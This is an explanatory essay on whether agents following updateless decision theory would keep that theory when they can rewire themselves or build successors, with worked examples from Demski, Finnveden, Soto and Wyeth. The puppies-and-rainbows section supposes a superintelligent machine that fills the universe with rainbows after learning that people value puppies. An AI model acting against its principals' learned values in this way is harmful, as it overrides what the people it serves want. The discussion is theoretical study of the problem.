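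The guard-and-inmate game is a less clean example than the two-button game, however. The post assumes that FDT assesses outcomes without updating, but the defecting guard counts only the guard's payoff. If she used the probabilities she held before learning her role, she would give each role an even chance. Her copy would respond to "guard" as she does whenever she was the inmate, so her expected payoff would be the average of the two players' payoffs, which is 3.5 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and −0.5 if neither does. Cooperating as the guard gives her at least 0.5, while defecting gives her at most 0.5. A UDT 1.0 agent who treats her role as one more observation will therefore cooperate here whatever she expects of the inmate, but the two-button game offers no such guarantee.

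### Assuming that the responses fit

Any proof that UDT 1.0 keeps itself has to exclude traps like the two buttons. For theorem 2, Demski and colleagues do this with an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent will actually follow, then each of that policy's responses, considered separately, must look at least as good to her as the response she will actually give. She therefore can't be stuck with a policy that she could improve only by changing several responses together.

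By theorem 2, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act if policy fairness and policy coordination hold. Suppose she did prefer one on some occasion, and so rewired herself. Policy fairness implies that her effective policy, which contains no rewiring, would be just as good overall as the policy that includes it. Policy coordination then implies that the effective policy's response on that occasion would look at least as good as rewiring, which contradicts the supposed preference.

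The two-button game shows how much the theorem depends on the coordination assumption. When q is one half, the agent rewires. Her effective policy is to press green twice without rewiring, which is worth $10 as a whole, but its first response is worth only $5 on its own. Policy coordination is therefore false. With the rewiring available, it is true only if q is 1, so the theorem covers this agent only if she is already sure that she will make the right choice next time.

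The paper contains much the same criticism. The agent trusts herself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that her decisions are good, not because of anything about how she makes them.

### Trusting a choice before making it

In theorem 3 the agent reasons about her own decision procedure. The theorem has the same conclusion as theorem 2, but Demski and colleagues replace both of its assumptions with five others:

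- Under limited self-modification, each self-modifying act changes her response to exactly one observation, which can't be the present one, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Under fine-grained fairness, a self-modifying act is worth exactly as much as its imitation together with the response it would have forced.
- Under knowledge of the decision procedure, she is certain that she will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though she need not know which act the rule will select.
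- Under action coordination, she is certain that the best later response, considered separately, is also the later response in the best pair of present and later responses.
- Under faith in joint argmax, she expects to do at least as well if her later response is "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as she would if someone named the best pair for her.

The proof compares the agent's options of rewiring herself and leaving herself alone. Here o is her present observation, o₂ is the later one, m is the self-modifying act, m′ is its imitation, and b is the response that m forces. "o → m" means "my response to o is m". In each line, a ranges over present acts that aren't self-modifying, and c ranges over all later responses.

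> E(u | o → m) = E(u | o → m′ and o₂ → b)
>
> ≤ the highest E(u | o → a and o₂ → c)
>
> ≤ the highest E(u | o → a and o₂ → the later response in the best pair)
>
> = the highest E(u | o → a and o₂ → the response UDT 1.0 selects)
>
> = the highest E(u | o → a)

The equality in the first line holds by fine-grained fairness. The second line follows because the best pair is at least as good as any other. Faith in joint argmax then lets her replace the named later response with a description of it. That description picks out the response UDT 1.0 would select, by action coordination. She already expects to give that response, by knowledge of the decision procedure, so she can drop the condition. The last line is the value of her best act that leaves her as she is, so rewiring can't be worth more.

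In the two-button game, the best pair of presses is green both times. On the second occasion, UDT 1.0 selects green if the probability that the first press was green is above one third. If the agent is certain that this condition holds and that she follows UDT 1.0, she can infer that she will press green, whereas theorem 2 had to assume this confidence. Not modifying herself is then worth the full $10. If she thinks the first press is more than two thirds likely to be red, action coordination fails and the present theorem doesn't apply.

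The inference brings back a technical problem that EDT also has. Once she is certain that she will press green, she can't evaluate pressing red. The paper's notation avoids this only for an agent who doesn't already know the details of her policy, but in such a small game she could easily work them out.

A common remedy is exploration, in which an agent occasionally chooses at random so that every act has a nonzero probability. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier forum post, warns that exploration breaks this kind of argument, because the agent may no longer choose the best act. Suppose the agent presses the wrong button 1% of the time on the second occasion. Leaving herself unchanged is then worth $9.90, while a rewiring that guarantees green is worth $10, so she would pay up to 10 cents for it.

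### How strong the assumptions are

Demski and colleagues are most troubled by the assumption of faith in joint argmax. It requires an agent's estimate of the best response's value to be at least as high as the actual value, before she has found that response. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption is stronger than knowing in the abstract that the best response has the highest value.

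Suppose the best of a great many later responses is worth $9. When the agent considers rewiring herself to give this response, she sees that it is worth $9. To value leaving the choice open, she relies on a general estimate of how well her later search will go. If that estimate is $8.50, she prefers to rewire herself, even though her later self would have found the same response. A reasoner who drew every conclusion at once would notice the mismatch and raise her estimate. For any other agent, the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. It doesn't require her to know what she will do, but it does require her to judge how good it will be as accurately as if she knew.

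The nested expectations cause a related difficulty. The agent has to hold beliefs about what her own beliefs imply, and unrestricted self-reference of this kind leads to contradictions. Christiano and colleagues proposed a consistent framework for it in 2013. Demski and colleagues think that working within it would improve the theorem, but no real agent could carry out the calculations it requires. (A separate difficulty is what prior an agent should have about calculations she hasn't finished.)

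The limit on self-modification matters most for whether an agent would keep her decision theory, because replacing UDT with another theory would normally change her responses to many observations. Theorem 3 has the most realistic account of self-trust, but it covers only acts that change her response to one observation. Theorems 1 and 2 allow an act to change any number of responses. According to the paper, the limit could probably be relaxed considerably, but not entirely for agents who learn from experience, because such an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

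Fine-grained fairness is also a stronger condition than it looks. Among other things, it requires that an agent's rewiring herself now provide as good evidence about what other agents do as her acting later would, and this need not be true.

Theorem 4, in the appendix, is a variant that simplifies two assumptions. The agent needs faith only in her choice of a single response, but learning one of her responses must never change which response is best elsewhere. No prior satisfies this second condition in the two-button game, because green is best if the other press is green and red is best if it is red. Demski and colleagues judged theorem 3, the version in the main text, to be better. The game supports that judgment, since theorem 3 at least allows for agents who expect to coordinate.

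### No preference for change, and no objection to it

All four theorems conclude that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify herself. That establishes reflective consistency but not reflective stability, because she may also approve successors that decide differently.

In the mugging table, three of the four policies are worth $45, and two of those three include rewiring, so UDT 1.1 gives the agent no reason to prefer the policy that leaves her as she is over the other two. She would be just as willing to replace herself with a lookup table that lists her response to every observation. The lookup table would pay Omega on heads, but it would not have a prior, calculate expected utilities or compare policies.

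If deciding in the same way only means making the same choices, the table does decide in the same way, and theorem 1 comes close to proving stability. As with P-bot, the agent would then approve a successor that chooses differently only if their policies tie, for instance because their choices differ only after observations to which her prior gives probability zero.

The UDT agent's indifference to installing the table also depends on policy fairness, which excludes the cost of thinking. If calculating expected utilities used one cent more electricity than looking up an entry, and installing the table were free, she would strictly prefer the table. If installing it cost a cent and thinking were free, she would strictly prefer to stay as she is. We could make UDT stable by assuming that modification costs a little, but that assumption would also stabilize any other agent who was merely indifferent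 to replacing herself.

### Later work

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a successor paper, *Communication & Trust*, written in 2025. The earlier paper treats self-modifying acts as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the later one, every act has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since self-modification can go wrong, and even crossing a road can lead to a head injury that affects all later decisions. Demski considers the later paper an incremental improvement.

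*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. It first lets the agent's estimate of her later choice fall short of the best pair's value by ε. This shortfall does not grow in the rest of the proof, so she can prefer rewiring by at most ε. In the example of the $9 response, ε is 50 cents.

To make the shortfall shrink, the author has the agent face the same problem repeatedly. The method comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which studies agents that can't perform every calculation relevant to their choices, such as agents offered bets on remote digits of pi. The agent estimates what each pair of responses will bring and checks her estimates against what she receives. The average shortfall per round tends to zero.

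An average gives little protection against permanent changes. An agent who rewires herself in the third round, while her estimates are still poor, may never get to use what she would have learned by the thousandth. She also evaluates her whole policy in each round using that round's estimates, so she is not quite a UDT agent who keeps to her original prior.

The basic version of the result in the unsigned manuscript also assumes that her response to one observation carries no information about her response to the other, and that some present response is best whatever the later one is. The second assumption excludes the two-button game. A different version needs neither assumption, provided that she tries every pair of responses infinitely often but ever more rarely. Rewiring was worth 10 cents at a 1% error rate, and that value would shrink towards zero as the rate fell. Under fine-grained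 fairness, she can learn what a rewiring is worth without rewiring herself, by performing the imitation and then choosing the forced response. The author notes that an agent who acts only once can't use this approach.

The author describes the result as reflectively stable. In the terms used here it is a form of reflective consistency, because the agent no longer prefers to rewire herself but may still be indifferent to doing so. The manuscript also keeps self-modification limited, and the agent and her modified self share one set of estimates. The author leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own estimates, as a newly built agent presumably would.

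Demski's planned research bears on that question, but in the updateful case rather than for UDT. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he wants to find out when one logical inductor should trust another. A logical inductor models a reasoner with limited computing power whose beliefs improve over time. In his project, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress.

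## When earlier and later decisions are correlated with different agents

An agent can modify herself now to give a certain response later, or she can wait and choose that response then. Her behaviour would look the same either way, but the two decisions may be evidence about different agents. For example, a programmer deciding what her program will do may tend to choose as other programmers do, while the running program may tend to choose as other copies of itself do.

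In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that this difference would lead an EDT agent to build a successor that follows neither EDT nor an updateless version of it. He has since extended the argument to UDT, where it conflicts with the claim that a UDT agent would keep following UDT.

Finnveden's argument leaves out predictors. Alice's cooperation can be evidence that Bob cooperates, either because they think alike or because Bob predicts her choice and responds to his prediction. Finnveden considers only the first case, assuming that nothing Alice does affects what Bob observes about her and that their choices are correlated only because they may follow similar algorithms. This excludes Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging but leaves cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a twin.

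### Choosing a program to play for you

In Finnveden's main example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. The choice is between a defect-bot, which never pays, and an updateless EDT agent, which evaluates its own acts by its builder's prior and utility function.

Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either program. She is almost certain that two updateless programs would make the same choice. But she doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about which program Bob deploys or what that program will do.

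If she deploys the updateless program, it will compare its two acts as follows:

> Pay: −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4
>
> Don't pay: $0

So it will pay. Alice can foresee this, and she expects Bob's updateless program to pay too if he deploys it. She therefore expects $5 from Bob's side whichever program she chooses. The updateless program is worth $4 to her and the defect-bot $5, so she deploys the defect-bot.

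Alice and the updateless program have the same prior and the same goals, but they are evaluating different decisions. The program's refusal to pay would be evidence that its counterpart also refuses, but Alice's decision to deploy a program that refuses would not be.

The example depends on this stipulation. If Alice's deploying the updateless program raised the probability that Bob deploys it by more than 10 percentage points, she would gain more than the $1 it costs her. The choices of two people who face the same decision for the same reasons might well be correlated that strongly. The example is more natural for builders who have little in common but whose programs are alike. It also requires that the programs can't see each other. Finnveden notes that the updateless program would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had deployed.

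### Acting on the parent's correlations

Alice wants a successor that helps some agents. Suppose a third builder, Carol, thinks much as Alice does, and Alice's choosing a program that will pay Carol's raises the probability that Carol chooses one that will pay Alice's by, say, 0.4. Installing such a program is then worth −$1 + 0.4 × $10 = $3 to Alice, so she installs one that pays Carol's program but not Bob's. It will pay Carol's program even if, by then, its own act is no evidence about what Carol's program does.

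Finnveden expects this to hold generally. Son-of-EDT tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when she chose it, and ignores correlations that only its own later choices have. An agent who follows EDT or updateless EDT (UDT 1.0 in the form Dai gave it) treats its own choice as evidence, and so would pay Bob's program. Son-of-EDT treats its parent's choice as evidence instead:

> Son-of-EDT: policy = argmax over π of E(u | my parent installed π)

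Here E is the parent's expectation when she chooses her successor.

Son-of-EDT is therefore close to a UDT agent when a predictor responds to what the agent will do and accounts for any rewiring along the way, because the parent's choice and the successor's are then equally good evidence about the prediction. The resemblance fails when the successor is correlated with agents that its parent was not.

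The earlier condition under which an EDT agent loses nothing by updating needs a similar qualification. It assumed that committing to a response in advance has the same value as choosing it after the observation. This is true of taking an umbrella after a bad forecast, but it can be false if someone else's choice is correlated with only one of the two decisions.

### Finding out who the parent was correlated with

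Alice may not know whom she is correlated with when she builds her successor. Finnveden measures the correlation by how much one agent's act raises the probability of the corresponding act by another:

> d(Bob | Alice) = P(Bob helps | Alice helps) − P(Bob helps | Alice refuses)

The probabilities are Alice's. If her successor later learns some fact e, there are four versions of this figure, and each kind of agent uses a different one:

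| | Before learning e | After learning e |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's choice as evidence about Bob | The EDT parent | Son-of-EDT |
| Successor's choice as evidence about Bob | An updateless EDT successor | An EDT successor |

An EDT successor differs from her EDT parent both in what she knows and in whose choice she treats as evidence. The parent wants only the knowledge to change.

An example with two agents in the same position shows the value of the new knowledge. Suppose each can pay $1 to send the other $3. Their correlation is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability, and a test will reveal which. If Alice pays without testing, she expects to lose $0.10, because she gains $0.50 if the correlation is 0.5 and loses $0.70 if it is 0.1. If she tests and pays only when the correlation is 0.5, she expects to gain $0.25 before the cost of the test. She would therefore want a successor that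 runs the test if it costs less than $0.25.

It is less obvious what to test when correlations run in only one direction. Suppose Alice regards her choice as evidence about Bob's, Bob regards his as evidence about Carol's, and Carol regards hers as evidence about Alice's, each with a correlation of 0.5. None of them sees a correlation in the other direction. This could happen if each had already seen most of the evidence about what one neighbour would do. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

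If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice. Alice therefore sends money to Carol, whose choice is evidence about Alice's, to get money from Bob.

Finnveden then supposes that each correlation is really either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and that finding out about any one of them costs 10 cents. Alice could adopt any of these policies:

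| Alice's policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Send to Carol without testing | −$1 + 0.5 × $3 = $0.50 |
| Test whether her choice is evidence about Bob's, and send to Carol only if it is | −$0.10 − $0.50 + 0.25 × $3 = $0.15 |
| Test whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and send to Carol only if it is | −$0.10 − $0.50 + 0.5 × $3 = $0.90 |

The second policy saves Alice half the payments. But if Bob follows the corresponding policy, he sends Alice money only when his choice turns out to be evidence about Carol's, which halves what Alice expects to receive. Under the third policy, Bob tests whether Alice's choice is evidence about his. He refuses her only when it isn't, and then her choice made no difference to his. Alice therefore saves half the payments without losing any of Bob's help.

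Alice therefore wants her successor to find out whose choices were evidence about hers. Finnveden finds this result surprising and says it still puzzles him. He thinks it depends on excluding predictors, since someone facing Newcomb's problem has good reason to find out how accurate the predictor is.

When the successor estimates these correlations, it must ignore what Alice chose. If it takes as given that Alice helped, the probability that she helped is 1 whatever Carol did. Carol's choice then appears to be no evidence about Alice's, so the successor would have no reason to help Carol.

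Finnveden's best guess is that the successor can safely use anything except the parent's choice and its effects. He shows that such evidence leaves the expected correlation unchanged:

> the sum over e of P(e) × [P(Alice helps | Carol helps, e) − P(Alice helps | Carol refuses, e)] = d(Alice | Carol)

The probabilities here are Carol's. The equation holds because, without prediction, Carol's choice doesn't change the probability of e. Learning e can raise or lower the correlation in a particular case, but doesn't lower it on average.

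A parent also has reason to worry about her successor learning its bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, and both would gain from a deal under which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. If Alice's successor learns that it is the powerful one before it is committed to the deal, it may no longer have a reason to help. An updateless successor could still honour the deal, but it would also act on correlations that Alice doesn't care about. Finnveden thinks an EDT agent would want a successor that avoids both problems, but he isn't sure exactly what algorithm it would use.

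### The argument applied to updateless decision theory

In 2024, Demski described the reflective consistency of UDT as a conjecture, and Finnveden replied that it was probably false. By a UDT agent's prior, the decision she will make tomorrow may be correlated with things that today's decision is not. From today's standpoint, it is bad to let her later self act on those correlations. Refusing to update doesn't help, because the two decisions can have different correlations under the same prior.

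An example with invented figures shows the conflict. A UDT 1.0 agent and a stranger will each have a chance to help the other, and neither will observe anything about the other's choice. Helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Today the agent can install a ban that will make her refuse to help, or leave herself free to choose later.

If she is free tomorrow, choosing to help raises the probability that the stranger helps her by 0.6. Leaving herself free today raises it by only 0.1 compared with installing the ban. She is all but certain that she will help if she is free. The two decisions therefore look like this:

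> Tomorrow, helping instead of refusing: 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8
>
> Today, permitting the help instead of banning it: 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7

Today she would pay up to 0.7 for the ban, although tomorrow she would be glad to help. She is not reflectively consistent.

It may seem odd that she can forbid herself to help and still expect help from the stranger. The following probabilities fit the figures above:

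| What she does | Probability that the stranger helps | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves herself free, then helps | 0.7 | 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 |
| Leaves herself free, then refuses | 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Installs the ban | 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |

The stranger's choice resembles the one she would make tomorrow if she were free to choose. Refusing tomorrow would therefore be strong evidence that the stranger refuses too. If she instead installs the ban today, she learns little about how she would have chosen, so she still thinks the stranger will probably help.

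At these stakes, helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability of being helped by more than one third. The two decisions conflict, and she has a reason to bind herself, only when one correlation is above one third and the other is below it. If we swap the correlations, so that today's decision has the stronger one, she will want to bind herself to help, because her later self would refuse.

### Demski's reply

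Before fully analysing the argument, Demski replied that results of this kind always depend on assumptions. He wanted to know which assumption would exclude the case, and how unfortunate it would be to need it. He suggested assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He called this a big assumption, but the sort he would expect a justification of UDT to need.

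Demski's reason comes from the fairness assumption, under which it doesn't matter how an agent arrives at her policy. He regards rewiring yourself now and deciding later as two ways of arriving at the same policy, so he didn't think a counterexample that treats them differently did much damage to the spirit of UDT.

Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably defeat his counterexample, but he wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. He asked Demski to consider a human deciding whether to program an AI to perform some act. A thousand years later, the AI has become a superintelligence running on a Jupiter-sized computer and must decide whether to perform it. Finnveden's intuition was that the human's decision would be correlated mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. He said he would be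 very interested in a proper defence of the claim that the two decisions typically have the same correlations.

### The assumption in the 2025 proofs

The proofs that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 rely on fairness assumptions that exclude cases where earlier and later decisions are correlated with different agents. Theorem 3 excludes them by assuming fine-grained fairness, under which a rewiring has the same value as its imitation plus the forced response.

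In the example, the self-modifying act is installing the ban, and its imitation is pretending to install it. We can suppose that the agent leaves herself free by pretending. The forced response is to refuse. Fine-grained fairness therefore requires the last two rows of the table to have the same value, but they are worth 0.3 and 1.8. If the ban were worth only 0.3, she would prefer to leave herself free and help, which is worth 1.1, and the conflict would disappear.

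Policy fairness excludes the case from theorems 1 and 2 in the same way. Installing the ban results in the same effective policy as pretending to install it and then refusing, so policy fairness requires the two to have the same expected utility. Choosing a whole policy at once, as UDT 1.1 does, doesn't avoid the problem. If the stranger's choice is correlated mainly with what a UDT 1.1 agent would do if she were free, the agent will want to be someone who would help if free but who makes sure she is never free.

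### How much the assumption costs

The name "fairness" makes the assumption sound weaker than it is. In the example, the agent's payoff depends only on whether she helps and whether the stranger does, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and nobody inspects her program or rewards her for how she thinks. The assumption still fails because of her beliefs about how the stranger's choice is related to each of her own. Demski remarks in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that such correlations are always subjective. The theorems therefore cover only agents who believe that rewiring themselves is as good evidence about others as the later act would be. An agent who has evidence against that belief can't adopt it just because it would make her decision theory stable.

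This is reasonable to believe in many of the standard problems. A predictor who works out what the agent will finally do, including any rewiring, responds the same way whether the payment is forced or freely chosen. An agent's exact twin, given the same opportunities, will match both her decision about rewiring and her later choice. An agent who only thinks for a few more minutes between the two decisions is unlikely to become correlated with very different people.

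A weaker version of the result holds if the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose rewiring is worth at most δ more than its imitation together with the forced response. Like the shortfall ε in faith in joint argmax, this error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent would pay at most δ to rewire herself. If being helped is worth 3 and the relevant probabilities differ by 0.01, then δ is 0.03. In the example they differ by 0.5, so δ is 1.5, and she would pay 0.7 for the ban. But if the stakes are high enough, even a small difference in correlation could give her a strong reason to rewire herself.

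Experience may not correct the problem either. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes an agent that learns by trying the imitation and the forced response in place of the rewiring, but this method itself relies on fine-grained fairness. In the example, the experiment would lead her to value the ban at 0.3, when by her prior it is worth 1.8.

The assumption is most problematic when the successor is very different from its builder. Demski and colleagues hope that results of this kind will eventually show when humans can justifiably trust AI systems. Finnveden's example is such a case, and the assumption is hard to defend there. It is also hard to defend when an AI builds a far more capable successor. The proofs therefore better support the claim that a UDT agent would leave her near-future self alone than the claim that she would hand over her decisions to a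 much more capable UDT agent.

Demski would count it as a success if UDT agents replaced UDT when the assumption fails but chose its successor sensibly. The agent who installs the ban arguably passes this weaker test, since she expects to gain 0.7 from it. Demski thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalized, and he would prefer a more general decision theory that agents would keep under weaker assumptions. But he expects that even his own generalization will need an assumption that rules out Finnveden's counterexample.

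## Poor starting beliefs and learning by calculation

A UDT agent evaluates everything by her prior, including any proposal to replace that prior. If she can write out a different set of probabilities in full, she will expect acting on them to do no better than acting on her own. She will therefore keep a bad prior as firmly as a good one. None of the theorems about UDT's reflective consistency requires the prior to be accurate.

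Demski gives a case in which this could be expensive. Omega tosses a single coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid on heads. Each weekly payment is always worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 by her prior, so under UDT she keeps paying. Demski expected that by the hundredth week readers would feel foolish giving up money for a branch that never happened, but several commenters didn't. One pointed out that the case hardly differs from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already agree with him.

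### Lizard World

Demski's other example makes the point better. Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy agrees with an updateful decision theory. She finds herself on Earth, sees no lizards, and meets Omega, with $10 at stake on heads and $100 on tails. A policy of paying is worth $45 if she is on Earth, but it forfeits the lizards' reward, L, if she is in Lizard World:

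> Value of a policy of paying Omega: ½ × $45 − ½ × L

She refuses to pay whenever L is above $45. Making the lizards less probable doesn't help if the reward is large enough. With a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of $45 million would still make her refuse.

An EDT agent who learned, before Omega tossed the coin, that she was on Earth would ignore the lizards and commit to paying if she could. The UDT agent does worse than her on the problem that people use to recommend UDT. The UDT agent also doesn't want to change, because her prior implies that a successor that paid Omega would do worse in expectation.

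An agent who has to learn what kind of world she lives in can't easily leave lizards out of her prior, because she doesn't know in advance which possibilities are silly. She needs a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds. The Solomonoff prior, a standard choice in theoretical work, gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate.

Dai doubted that this was a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might also start out convinced that a God who never intervenes in this life will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. In both cases the remedy seems to be a more reasonable prior. Demski agreed that the apple problem is real but thought UDT was worse off. An updateful agent is stuck only with hypotheses her evidence can't refute, whereas a UDT agent can have conclusive evidence that she isn't in Lizard World and still act for the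 lizards' sake.

Another commenter suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards a policy there could be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. He thinks that with a broad prior that nobody designed to avoid the problem, other possible worlds will probably influence the agent's acts in many situations more than what she knows about her own world does. This seems right, because it would be remarkable for a prior to make them cancel exactly. A third suggestion was to spend limited computing power on the more likely worlds and ignore the rest. That might work in practice, but the agent would no longer be maximizing expected utility by her full prior.

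### Puppies and rainbows

A prior can also cause trouble without containing anything as odd as lizards. Demski imagined people who want a machine to use their prior, have narrowed it down to two candidates, and expect the machine to be able to work out which is right. He argued that the machine should then update on the answer. The forum user cousin_it replied that ordinary UDT already handles such cases. Suppose one of two envelopes holds $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. If a UDT agent has time, she will do the calculation and open the right envelope. Otherwise she will open neither.

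Demski developed his answer in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), using an example about values. People are about to build a superintelligent machine that follows UDT 1.1. They know that humans ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that the machine will find out which within seconds of starting. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

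The best policy depends on whether each hypothesis about values assigns value only to what happens in its own world. Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour" if it also assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false, a phenomenon that the forum user Diffractor discovered and named. The machine has four policies, with these expected utilities:

| Policy | Only one's own world counts | Both worlds count equally |
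|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people value in that world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, matching the world gives an even chance of 100 or 90, an average of 95, and UDT recommends it. The machine behaves as if it had updated on what people value. In the second column, always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies. The 200 counts the rainbows made in both worlds. The average is 100, which is higher than the 95 for matching, so a UDT machine will make rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies.

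With these figures, UDT goes wrong only if the hypotheses are very nosy. Let k be the value of rainbows or puppies in the other world as a fraction of their value at home. Always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + k), which exceeds 95 only if k is above 0.9. This threshold is the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows, so if rainbows were worth 1,000 and puppies still 90, any k above 0.09 would be enough. A value system whose goals are easy to satisfy can therefore override the others even when it gives little weight to other worlds.

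A utility function can count puppies in a world that doesn't exist, as long as some fact in the actual world tracks what would happen in the other one. For example, someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. Mathematical truths would also do, since they include good descriptions of both worlds. Demski thinks such facts are hard to rule out, and he doesn't want to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy.

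An EDT machine would find out that people valued puppies and make puppies. If it could rewrite itself before finding this out, it would adopt a policy of always making rainbows, because that raises its expected utility by 5. EDT fails reflective consistency here and UDT passes it, yet most people would rather live in puppy-world with an unmodified EDT machine.

One commenter denied that UDT makes a mistake in this example, arguing that if rainbows are equally valuable in both worlds on one hypothesis, and puppies are on the other, there is no point in finding out which world we are in, and we should make whichever is cheaper. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds simply describe what people want, but wrong if they describe uncertainty about people's true values, because making rainbows then risks an avoidable catastrophe. The commenter answered that this distinction disappears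 because both hypotheses are nosy. The commenter is right if we judge by expected utility alone. Anyone who chooses the 95 over the 100 must have some reason other than maximizing expected utility by the prior.

Two other suggestions in the comments are that the machine's builders asked for the wrong thing. According to the first, people don't hold a fixed probability over two value systems. They want the machine to follow a good process for finding out what they value, so the builders should have told it to do that. According to the second, the builders should have asked the machine to make its actions in its own world match what it learns there, instead of maximizing the total across all worlds. Either change would prevent the catastrophe, but only by giving the machine different goals.

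### Choosing too soon

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, describes a general trade-off behind these examples. Suppose an agent might face a counterfactual mugging over whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If she calculates the digit and acts on the result, she can no longer cooperate with the self who would have found the opposite result. But knowing the digit might help her with many other things.

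The trade-off disappears if she can foresee exactly how the digit will matter. If its only other use will be to answer a question in a television quiz, she can resolve to use it there and ignore it when Omega calls. In practice, she can't list every situation in advance, so she has to guess which information it will be safe to act on. Her guess depends on the beliefs she has when she commits, and if those are wrong, she may be stuck with a bad guess. This is what Soto means by saying that updateless agents can have trapped priors.

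Other agents make the problem worse, because each may gain by committing first. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses 1, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves loses nothing, and each loses 10 in a crash. Suppose each driver expects that if she waits, the other will commit to keep going and she will have to swerve. She also thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will commit whatever she does. Committing now is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, and waiting is worth −1, so both drivers commit and each loses 10.

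Each driver chose the best policy by her prior, so by that prior she has no reason to want a different decision theory. Thinking longer might have saved them, but each had a reason not to. If she had discovered that the other was certain to keep going, she would have swerved, and a driver who foresaw this would have taken advantage of it. Both drivers therefore rush to commit before learning anything, which is known as a commitment race.

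Yudkowsky replied that this isn't updatelessness as he understands it. On his account, learning is just responding to new information as your past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Information can't harm her, because it doesn't stop her from coordinating with her other possible selves, unless someone punishes her specifically for having learned it. He thought that anyone who did this would end up worse off.

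Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn freely. But he objected that the agent must still use her prior to decide which later acts should depend on which information, and that no rule for this works whatever she believes. Two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash badly. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at beliefs that let them avoid this. So Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent need not fear information, but she still depends on having a good prior.

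Cole Wyeth, who calls himself a bit of an outsider to work on UDT, traces the problem to the value Bayesians place on consistency. Consistent beliefs protect an agent from the sure losses of a Dutch book, and Wyeth thinks consistency is a good standard when the agent's prior has some basis in the situation. But UDT also requires consistency with commitments that an earlier self would have made, and it isn't clear how early that self should be. One answer is as early as possible, even before the agent existed, since others may have studied her program when deciding whether to create her. She would then be bound by the judgement of someone who knew only what pure reason could tell her about the universe. If she must also keep her early mathematical beliefs, she could follow a foolish strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics.

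Wyeth's alternative is to use EDT to choose policies based on everything the agent now knows, which amounts to son-of-EDT. It does well on Newcomb-like problems that the agent foresaw when she chose her policy, and Wyeth thinks this is all we can reasonably ask. An agent who chooses her policy after a year on Earth will have stopped worrying about lizards, but she will refuse Omega if it tossed its coin during that year and she saw the coin land heads.

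The proposal works only if the agent doesn't fix her policy too early. Wyeth admits that an EDT agent who could rewrite herself from the moment of her creation might fix her policy while she still knew almost nothing, and then have much the same problems as a UDT agent. He hopes that she would need to do a lot of mathematics before she saw a reason to rewrite herself, and he thinks it unsafe to give a new agent that power anyway. He doesn't claim that an EDT agent would keep using EDT, and he suspects that whatever replaces it may be a patchwork of special rules instead of a tidy theory.

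### Letting the prior change

Other researchers still judge policies from an early standpoint, as UDT does, but allow the probabilities used there to improve. LessWrong's short entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited by Demski in May 2026) describes their common aim as a compromise between never revising these probabilities and updating them on all the evidence.

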